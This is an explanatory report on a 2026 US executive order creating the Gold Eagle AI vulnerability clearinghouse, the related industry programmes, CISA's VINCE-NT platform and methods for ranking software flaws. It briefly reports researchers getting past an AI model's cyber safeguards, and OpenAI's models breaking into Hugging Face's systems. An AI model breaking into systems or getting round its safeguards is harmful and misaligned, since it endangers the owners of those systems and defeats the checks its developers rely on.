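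Finally, the clearinghouse coordinates the distribution of patches, though it need not deliver them itself. For picread, it could warn the scan viewer's maker early, set a common release date and alert the hospitals. The clause does not require a hospital to install the update, or anyone to check that it did.

The sentence omits several practical matters, including how long the clearinghouse may keep a flaw secret and when it should request a CVE number. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed the clearinghouse's governance, its procedures and its participants' duties among the questions agencies still had to answer.

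### Tools, grants and staff

Three neighbouring clauses could help the clearinghouse, although none of them mentions it.

Section 2(c) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance. Such directives bind only federal civilian agencies. CISA's directive of 10 June on patching priorities, issued eight days after the signing, fits this part of the order. The guidance was also meant to expand federal services that support AI-enabled defence, and to help state and local governments get security tools, along with infrastructure operators as small as a community bank, a local utility or a hospital in a rural area. Where appropriate, these tools may include the most capable AI models. A rural hospital with one IT technician would also need people to check what the model finds and carry out the repairs.

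Section 2(e) required the White House budget office to determine, within 30 days, whether existing federal programmes had grant money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". It only required officials to look for available funds, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it as an instruction to establish a grant programme. Detection was no longer the bottleneck by June, and more money for it could add to the backlog facing picread's volunteers.

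Section 2(f) gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program. It sets no hiring target and assigns none of the recruits to the clearinghouse. Axios reported that the Trump administration had earlier made significant cuts to CISA's staff and funding, so the agency could use the recruits.

### Early access to new models

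Section 3 caused most of the trouble in May. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop, with advice from other offices, a secret test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

The test is a classified benchmark that officials use to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot refuse this label, and the government shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate". The label formally brings no duties, and it is hard to apply to a model that the developer has not shown to anyone.

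Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is likely to qualify. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under Section 3, the government's 30 days come before a developer's partners get early access to a model. Many press accounts wrongly described them as the 30 days before public release. Anthropic planned no public release of Claude Mythos Preview, but the government's 30 days would still have come before the Glasswing partners received it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access may last.

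Early access would probably produce many new flaw reports, as Glasswing did. A bank that received a new model before its public release could use it to search the bank's own software and the libraries built into that software. Yet no clause requires trusted partners to report the flaws they find to the clearinghouse, or entitles clearinghouse members to become trusted partners, so whoever ran the two schemes would have to connect them.

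Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for a permit system, but the clause does not ban licensing or limit powers they have under other laws.

### What became of the framework

The government used one of those other powers on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls took both models off the market. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which it said the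 government had requested. The general release followed on 9 July, still before the voluntary framework existed.

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to it. The White House did not publish the framework.

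Outsiders therefore know only what unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting have said. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Several offices share the review.

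The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a serious gap for defenders, because open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are now close behind the closed ones. A voluntary American review might not have reached that Chinese model anyway, but the exclusion means that early access can give defenders a head start only over attackers who would use closed models.

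Even companies that had seen the framework had trouble working with it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they were relying largely on memory. Sources said in September that they still did not know how to start a review or who would see their models. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, an issue that had become pressing in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

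On 9 September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the document (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Semafor). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the document covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There is an obvious reason to keep a benchmark secret, since a published one could show attackers which models to use and developers how to stay below the threshold. It is harder to see why the procedure for submitting a model must be secret too.

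### No new money, powers or rights

The order provides no money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with funds Congress has approved or may approve later. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The Treasury could move staff and money from other work, or rely on companies to contribute theirs, but validation on the scale the order describes would be expensive.

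The order also creates no new legal authority. A president can direct federal agencies to use the powers they have, but only Congress can give them new ones. The order therefore doesn't let the Treasury demand a company's findings or make a software maker write a patch, and it gives companies no new protection from lawsuits over what they share. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the laws it cites were already in force.

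Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the clearinghouse holds back a warning about picread and an attacker then shuts down a hospital, the hospital cannot sue on the basis of the order. No one could use the order to make the Treasury meet the 2 July deadline either. A later president can also revoke the order, as Trump did on the first day of his second term with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which contained some similar tasks.

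### Disputes over how much power the order gives

Some critics thought the order was too weak. Loring and colleagues argue that it creates the parts of an oversight system but not the power to block a model's release, and that the developers most likely to volunteer are those that already test their models carefully. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, called the benchmark a "sturdy foundation" but criticized the review for not being binding. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing.

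Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the leaked draft as a modest step. They accepted that the government might favour some companies when choosing trusted partners, and that a voluntary scheme could become a template for a compulsory one. But they argued that without an order, officials would still seek access to new models, through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They counted the clearinghouse among the parts on the government's own defences, which they considered about the least controversial response possible.

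Others thought the order, or the way officials used it, gave the government too much power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, citing the export controls on Anthropic and, soon afterwards, OpenAI's limited release. A company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market may not feel free to decline a request. This is a good argument about the release of new models but a weaker one about the clearinghouse, because no company is known to have faced similar pressure to hand over flaw reports.

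Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns of a different outcome, in which officials and a few leading companies willingly cooperate to control who gets the best models. The order doesn't set criteria for trusted partners or limit how long their early access lasts, so officials and companies could restrict a model to favoured partners indefinitely.

A similar fear is that an agency could exploit the reported flaws. The NSA spies on foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones, and an unpatched flaw is useful for spying. The order has the Treasury consult the NSA's director, among other officials, and contains no rule against an agency exploiting a flaw that a company reported for repair. But the order does not give the government control over disclosure, so a company that distrusts the clearinghouse can send its report straight to picread's maintainers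 and publish on the usual schedule.

Collecting the reports also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of AI models and cyber threats in one place. Details of unpatched flaws would make such a system an even more attractive target, and the order includes no security requirements for the clearinghouse's own records.

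## June and July 2026: industry programmes and the launch of Gold Eagle

The 2 July deadline passed without any public sign of the clearinghouse. In the six weeks between the order and the launch on 14 July, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models and then let the company restore them. Meanwhile, technology companies and banks were building three programmes of their own to fix open-source software. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, officials said it was already receiving and checking reports, but they were still building the system for passing them on.

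### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

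According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some of its own older ones, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would essentially stop new releases if everyone were held to that standard. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its view of how minor the bypass was deserves some caution.

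On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

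In the post that announced the models' return, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse. It offered the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic did not describe any of this as a condition for lifting the controls. It had its own reasons to want a clearinghouse, since its reviewers could not keep up with its findings. In April it had suggested that an independent body take over such work.

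Still, an AI company that expects to release another model soon has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who run Gold Eagle, while a water utility or a volunteer maintainer has much less to fear from saying no. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

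### Lightwell: repairing the versions companies already use

IBM and its open-source software subsidiary, Red Hat, announced Project Lightwell on 28 May, five days before Trump signed the order. IBM (2026) promised $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers. The eleven early adopters it named were all banks or payment companies, including Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Visa.

Lightwell is a commercial service for companies that cannot easily move to the newest version of an open-source library. The maker of the hospital's scan viewer, for example, may have used the same version of picread for years. A newer version might behave differently and require months of testing. Lightwell's engineers and AI models can backport the fix, which means adding the missing size check to the old version. They also submit their fixes to the original project, so picread's volunteers can add them to the public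 version.

IBM (2026) launched the service commercially on 8 July, splitting it into two tiers. Lightwell Network gives subscribers a library of more than 6,500 repaired packages, with digital signatures to show that nobody has altered them. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier lets a member report a flaw in confidence and request a fix for the version it runs, under an embargo. Only financial companies could join Premier at first. IBM and Red Hat planned to extend it to government, healthcare and telecommunications but gave no dates.

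### Athena: protection before publication

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, announced Athena on 16 June. Its founding members included the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare, and the consultancy PwC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*.

Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* describes the process. A member that finds a flaw using an AI model submits it through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version already fixes it. It then builds a private, repaired version, which members can use for 30 days before the flaw becomes public.

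During the embargo, Chainguard also gives the details to security and network companies, which can write rules that block an attack before it reaches the faulty program. Chainguard gives the examples of a rural water plant and a regional hospital with one IT person, neither of which is likely to patch in time. The protection requires no work from them, so it is probably the most useful part of Athena for small operators. But Chainguard's claim that "everyone stays protected" goes too far, because a network rule only helps operators whose traffic passes through a product that applies it.

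At launch, Athena reported more than 20,000 findings processed and 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Three weeks later, Chainguard (2026) reported more than 40,000 findings and rated 42% of them high or critical.

In its July announcement, Chainguard called all of these "vulnerabilities", but many probably weren't new, distinct flaws. Its website, with updates running to November, lists 21,175 "validated zero days" (confirmed flaws that had no public fix when they were found), about half the July total. The difference could include duplicates, false alarms, flaws already fixed and reports not yet checked, but Chainguard gives no breakdown.

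Publication also took longer than planned. At the launch in June, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected the first coordinated disclosures in about a month. The company announced on 28 September that they were starting.

### Akrites: one contact for maintainers

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, announced Akrites on 25 June. Akrites has the broadest membership of the three programmes. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, Citi, JPMorganChase, IBM, Red Hat and Chainguard. Other organisations can join if they contribute engineers or money to open-source security. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, provides the first funding.

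Akrites is meant to stop several companies from sending the same maintainers separate reports and conflicting patches. Its members share a response team and a disclosure process. If three companies find the flaw in picread, its volunteers should hear about it once, from a team they know, and decide for themselves how to fix it. If a critical project has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and repair the latest version.

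Akrites also plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can use the flaws. According to SecurityWeek, the Linux Foundation said it would measure success by the patches operators deploy, not those developers publish. This is a demanding standard, since ordinary coordinated disclosure ends at publication. The foundation published no counts of reports or patches for Akrites in June.

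Some open-source developers doubted the plan. Albert Veli wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that Akrites sounded similar to a private list where Linux distributors already coordinate fixes. Veli worried that the two would become parallel processes and split the community unless they cooperated.

Jonathan Corbet, a long-standing Linux developer, questioned the secrecy. He argued that a flaw isn't really secret if AI models can find it, and that an embargo may only delay the fix. Anthropic's scans give this some support, because they found many flaws more than once. But ending embargoes would expose products whose makers had not yet included the fix. A short embargo seems reasonable for flaws that only the best restricted models can find, but is harder to defend for those that a downloadable model can find in an afternoon.

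### Overlaps and gaps between the programmes

Chainguard played down its rivals in *Summer of Clearinghouses*, which says that Athena was already running when the company announced it, whereas the others, as far as outsiders could tell, "didn't exist yet". But the programmes overlap and partly depend on one another. Athena passes a flaw to Akrites if the latest version of the software has it. If only older versions do, Chainguard handles the disclosure and gives everyone the patch files on the day of publication. IBM and Red Hat, which run Lightwell, also belong to Akrites.

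JPMorganChase takes part in all three, and in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A large bank can afford to staff four programmes, but a rural hospital can't, and it may not know that its scan viewer contains picread.

All three programmes concentrate on open-source software. Flaws in private code, such as the code that the maker of the water plant's control system wrote itself or the closed software in a medical device, fall outside their main work. A government clearinghouse could cover these flaws, because the order's clause on the clearinghouse applies to software vulnerabilities in general. It could also use CISA's contacts to reach operators that have never heard of Akrites.

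### The missed deadline

The Treasury may have met the 2 July deadline privately. The order did not require an announcement, and reports were already coming in by 14 July. But companies that wanted to take part had no public address, rules or contact.

The following week, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop published *Found fast, fixed slow*, an opinion piece from HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability disclosure programmes. The piece warned that haste could produce a clearinghouse that worked like a committee, "collecting information, convening meetings, and then stalling" at everything after discovery, which HackerOne considers the hard part. In HackerOne's view, a clearinghouse that mainly coordinated scanning would only create a larger backlog.

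HackerOne proposed that the clearinghouse use software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. The list for the hospital's scan viewer would include picread, so the clearinghouse would know whom to warn. The company also wanted agencies to publish how many reports turn out to be real, how long patches take and how many operators install them. HackerOne had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells services of this kind and urged the government to build on the private sector's experience. But its diagnosis fits Anthropic's figures, in which reports far outnumber known patches.

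### The announcement on 14 July

The White House statement described Gold Eagle as a "new operational model for cyber defense". The clearinghouse would use frontier AI, reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders in government and industry a ranked list of threats and fixes. It would rely on the government's "existing authorities and resources", consistent with an order that provided no new powers or money.

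Much of the statement is praise from senior officials. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth spoke of bringing "a wartime footing to the cyber domain". Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, found that the launch contained much such language but little detail about how the clearinghouse would work.

The statement says little about results. It reports that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws from several industries and to coordinate "scanning verifications", a term it does not explain, but it mentions no completed patches. Some coverage made the programme sound further along. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), for example, listed help with deploying software fixes among the work already begun. The White House said only that Gold Eagle would "ultimately" ensure the security of the nation's software.

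National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and a senior official whom the White House barred reporters from naming gave more detail on a press call. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes the official as saying that a team of government and industry engineers was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. This went further than the written statement, but the official did not say how many engineers were on the team, who employed them or whether they had fixed any flaws yet.

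Together, the two accounts separate what was running from what was still to come:

- **Running, according to officials:** receiving reports, validating them and ranking them.
- **Under construction:** a system for sending details of flaws to the people who need them without leaks.
- **Planned:** searching for new flaws with closed AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The unfinished part, a safe way to tell product makers and operators about a flaw, matters most to the hospital and the water plant. Until that worked, Gold Eagle's engineers could confirm and rank the problem in picread, but few of the people exposed to it could act on their work. Officials could have sent urgent warnings in other ways, such as through CISA's ordinary channels, but nobody on the call is reported to have described doing so.

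Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped the government build the platform for receiving reports. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* and The Record both call it "VINTS", probably a mishearing of VINCE-NT, the platform CISA opened in September. The senior official also said Gold Eagle depended on the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information. That law was due to expire that September.

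Officials expressed "full support" for open-source maintainers on the call but, as far as published accounts show, did not announce any money for them. Picread's volunteers therefore had no indication of whether the promised help would be funding, engineers or just fewer duplicate reports.

### What the government did not disclose

Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies taking part. It referred only to "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". The open-source partners might include the Linux Foundation, since Akrites had promised to coordinate with government efforts, but neither the statement nor the accounts of the call confirm this.

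The government also did not disclose:

- who would manage Gold Eagle from day to day, beyond the Treasury's overall responsibility
- its budget
- how many reports it had received or validated
- how many patches had resulted.

There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of participants could show attackers which companies hold details of unpatched flaws. Totals are much less sensitive, and Gold Eagle could have published them as Anthropic does, even if the first numbers were small. Without them, outsiders could not tell a working clearinghouse from HackerOne's committee. In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

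Anthropic's involvement is the best documented. It had publicly promised to participate, and two weeks later the senior official said that Gold Eagle would use Anthropic's model, Mythos. These are separate commitments, because the government can run Mythos without receiving the thousands of findings Anthropic already has. Those findings might be more useful at first than another round of scanning. In its promise, Anthropic did not say how many it would share, or whether it would share them before telling the maintainers.

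OpenAI's role was less clear. The company belonged to Akrites, but it is not known to have made a similar promise to join the clearinghouse before the launch, and officials did not name it as a participant. Its findings could still have reached Gold Eagle through Akrites if the two programmes had agreed to share reports, but neither had announced such an agreement.

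## July to September 2026: how a report moves through Gold Eagle

At the July launch, officials presented Gold Eagle as an operation that would find flaws, rank them and get them patched. Since then, the government has given the most detail about just one part, the software that sorts incoming reports before an analyst opens a case. CISA published a fact sheet about this software on 14 August. Two weeks earlier, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) had noted that the agencies had not yet issued guidance on how the programme would work.

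In the fact sheet, CISA describes Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE, the existing platform for disclosure cases. Jamison (2026) writes in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that it helps take in, validate and deduplicate reports. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Geller reports a similar account from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), in which the system takes in reports, uses AI to analyse and rank them, and delivers them to CERT/CC.

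In the table below, "documented" means CISA has put it in writing, and "reported" means journalists attribute it to officials or to SEI.

| Stage | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Gold Eagle accepts AI-assisted reports in bulk (documented) | The format, and who may submit |
| Automated analysis | AI analyses the reports (reported) | Which model, and how often it is wrong |
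| Deduplication | Gold Eagle looks for repeated reports (documented) | The method |
| Validation | Gold Eagle supports it (documented); government and industry engineers sort the results (reported) | Who makes the final decision |
| Ranking | AI helps to set priorities (reported) | The criteria |
| Handover | Qualifying reports open VINCE cases (documented); CERT/CC receives them (reported) | How CERT/CC and CISA's analysts divide the cases |
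| Private work with the maker | CISA's usual disclosure standards apply (documented) | Whether Gold Eagle's engineers help write patches |
| Distribution of fixes | Officials were building a secure system in July (reported) | Whether they have finished it |

### Two ways to submit a report

Early accounts disagreed about who could use Gold Eagle. Cybersecurity Dive wrote at the launch that anyone could report a flaw to it through VINCE, while the law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote that it was not available for public use. Both could be right, judging by the fact sheet. Gold Eagle handles "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" at scale, but CISA tells people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Anyone could already send a report through VINCE, but the bulk route seems to require an arrangement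 with CISA. In a notice that appears in APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026), the Federal Transit Administration asks interested companies to email CISA's clearinghouse team.

The boundary between the two routes is unclear. A bank that runs Mythos over all its software would presumably use Gold Eagle. A student who finds one flaw with a chatbot's help could plausibly use either. The transit notice's phrase "AI-related vulnerabilities" is also somewhat confusing, because it could mean flaws in AI products. CISA's wording concerns flaws that people report with the help of AI, and these can be in any software.

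CISA might want a second route because the ordinary web form would be tedious to fill in for thousands of reports. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs, what the attacker gains and how the reporter found the flaw. The reporter can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. This works well for a researcher with one flaw, or with several in the same product, but Anthropic had sent more than 5,000 reports to open-source projects by November.

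CISA presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to what companies and open-source communities already do, calling it a "powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting" in a release quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A finder can still write directly to picread's volunteers. A hospital under attack should still report the incident through the normal channels, as Wiley Rein's alert points out.

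### The move to VINCE-NT

On 17 September, five weeks after the fact sheet, CISA moved from VINCE to VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself. The improvements CISA announced include a simpler form, better tools for picking out urgent reports, partly automated publication of advisories and more support for cases with many parties (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

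Some changes mainly standardise terms and formats. In VINCE-NT, the finder is a "reporter", the maker or maintainer is a "supplier" and the product is a "component". According to French, its records of affected products also follow the formats of CVE and other security advisories more closely. This could matter for a library like picread, because a hospital's security software can match a well-structured record against its list of installed products. SC Media asked CISA how the platform uses automation and what makes it more secure, but CISA had not replied when French's article appeared.

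CISA planned to move active cases over the following weeks, and a coordinator would tell the participants the date for each one. Inactive cases stay on the old platform. CERT/CC keeps that platform open and still accepts reports. But since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to submit it through VINCE-NT. A reporter who misses this notice could send the picread flaw to CERT/CC and wrongly assume that CISA has it too.

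It is not publicly known whether Gold Eagle now runs on VINCE-NT. Neither Poireault nor French links Gold Eagle to the new platform. CISA said in August that qualifying reports would open cases in VINCE, and it now manages all its disclosure cases in VINCE-NT, so any Gold Eagle cases it handles are probably there. But SEI said that reports go to CERT/CC, which can still work on the old platform. If both are true, Gold Eagle's cases could be split between two platforms, and the two teams would have to compare records to avoid working on the same flaw.

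In July, The Record and CyberScoop printed the platform's name as "VINTS". The officials probably said "VINCE", which sounds the same as "vints" in most American speech. Both outlets gave the original platform's full name next to the abbreviation, and Cybersecurity Dive's account of the briefing has "VINCE". "VINTS" could instead be an early reference to VINCE-NT, since CyberScoop called the platform new. But VINCE-NT was still two months away, and its login address spells the name "vincent", which suggests a different pronunciation.

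### One flaw, three reports

Suppose that three people find picread's missing size check in the same week, each with a different AI model:

- A bank's security team scans the open-source code in its products. It submits a test image, a proof of concept and a suggested patch through Gold Eagle.
- A testing company examines the hospital's scan viewer without access to its source code. Its report, also through Gold Eagle, describes a crash in the viewer and doesn't mention picread.
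- A student uses a downloadable model on a two-year-old copy of picread and fills in the public form.

CISA has not explained how Gold Eagle recognises duplicates. Comparing the text of the reports would probably miss the second one, which names a different product. Running the test images would be more reliable. An analyst, or an AI model with access to an isolated computer, could open all three images in picread with a tool that detects writing outside the reserved memory, then apply the bank's one-line patch and try again. If none of the images causes a fault after the patch, the three reports probably describe the same flaw.

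This test can also mislead. Suppose the bank had instead suggested a patch that rejects every image above a certain size. If the student's test image was over that size, the patch would stop it even if it exploited an unrelated flaw. The clearinghouse would then close the student's report as a duplicate, and a smaller image could still exploit that flaw after everyone had installed the patch. Someone therefore has to understand why the patch works before merging the reports.

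Running the images also proves that the fault exists, but not that an outsider can reach it. If the viewer only opens pictures from the hospital's own scanners, for example, an attacker would first have to break into one of them. An engineer who knows the viewer can check this much faster than one who only has the crash report.

The student's report could still go unmatched because it arrived through the public form. If Gold Eagle compares only the reports in its own queue, a person has to find the match, as Bean's analysts at Idaho National Laboratory do when they search old cases.

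Not every confirmed flaw needs a coordinator. CERT/CC considers, among other things, whether the maker has stopped answering (typically for about two weeks), whether the flaw affects several makers, and whether it could cause damage across a country or the world. The Picread flaw qualifies because many companies have built Picread into their products. If the flaw were only in the scan viewer and its maker replied the next day, CERT/CC might leave the maker and the person who reported it to sort it out. CISA's criteria for opening a case from a Gold Eagle report may be similar, but Jamison's account of the fact sheet doesn't list them.

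### Severity, likelihood and consequences

Someone now has to decide how urgently picread needs attention. Gold Eagle's ranking method is not public. Defenders commonly use three public methods, which measure different things and can rank the same flaws differently.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, an analyst answers eight questions about the attack and the damage it could do, and most answers have a fixed numerical weight. An attacker who exploits picread can read data, change it and stop the program. Each of these counts as a high loss, with a weight of 0.56, so the impact part of the score is:

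6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The second part measures how easy the attack is. Imagine a website that uses picread to open every picture a stranger uploads. The attacker can work over the internet (0.85), under ordinary conditions (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without a victim's help (0.85):

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two parts add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8, a critical score. In the hospital, a clerk has to open the file on a local computer, so CVSS replaces the first 0.85 with 0.55 and the last 0.85 with 0.62. This lowers the second part to 1.83 and the total to 7.8, which is high but not critical. People who score a library usually assume a reasonable worst case, so picread would probably get 9.8, and the hospital would see that score even though the flaw is less serious there.

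FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that calculates daily the probability that attackers will try to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. A flaw can be severe under CVSS but unlikely to be exploited according to EPSS. In 2024, the vulnerability database Vulners listed a flaw in VINCE itself with a severity of 8.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.2%. SEI's post *Probably Don't Rely on EPSS Yet* weighs the system's strengths and weaknesses. A more basic problem for Gold Eagle is that EPSS only covers flaws with a published CVE record. The clearinghouse has to rank picread while the flaw is still secret, so it can't use an EPSS score.

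The third method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), comes from SEI and CISA. It is a decision tree, so it produces a recommended action instead of a number. CISA's version asks:

1. Are attackers using the flaw, or is there at least a public proof of concept?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
4. How much could an attack harm essential services and the public's well-being?

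There are four possible outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track\*" means the same but with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving managers and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved.

Suppose Gold Eagle's analysts are ranking three flaws that affect the same water utility. Picread is in the control-room screens, and an attack would require someone there to open a malicious picture. The second flaw lets anyone on the internet freeze the utility's remote-access gateway, using attack code that is already public. The third, in the web page for booking plant tours, lets a malicious link change what a visitor sees, and attackers are already using it elsewhere. The EPSS figures in the table are invented, but the other results follow from the published rules.

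| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | EPSS | CISA's SSVC tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picread, still secret | 9.8 (first) | No score | Track\* (second) |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 (second) | 4% (second) | Attend (first) |
| Tour booking page | 6.1 (third) | 90% (first) | Track (third) |

Each method ranks a different flaw first. The SSVC order seems the most sensible for this utility, because losing the gateway could cut engineers off from the pumps and anyone can download the attack code. The CVSS score doesn't reflect what the affected machine is used for or whether attackers have a working exploit. EPSS doesn't measure the consequences of an attack, so a utility that relied on it alone would fix the flaw in its tour booking system first.

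SSVC would be less helpful for sorting thousands of newly found flaws. Nearly all of them would get the same answer to the first question, because nobody outside the disclosure process knows about them yet. That leaves twelve combinations of answers in CISA's tree, and nine of them lead to "Track". The clearinghouse would end up with a few urgent flaws and a very large group with the same priority, and would need another way to rank that group.

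The answers can also change overnight. If someone published an exploit for picread, SSVC would move it from "Track\*" to "Attend", and the first real attacks would move it to "Act". *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, on 8 November and set up vulnerable copies as decoys. The first attacks came the next day, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 in 23 days. By 4 December, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws still had no OpenEMR entry, although CISA accepts attacks on decoys as evidence. A clinic that waited for CISA's list would have been exposed for weeks, though VulnCheck has an interest in pointing out the gap because it publishes a competing catalogue.

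### Can one ranking suit everyone?

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the June directive on patching priorities, uses four factors that largely overlap with SSVC. Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, argue that three of these factors are facts about the flaw, while the fourth, how exposed the system is, depends on the user. Gold Eagle could in principle determine the first three centrally. CISA already publishes its assessments of them and says the service covers every CVE, but Verma and Hindman, who work for the security company Securin, put its coverage at under half.

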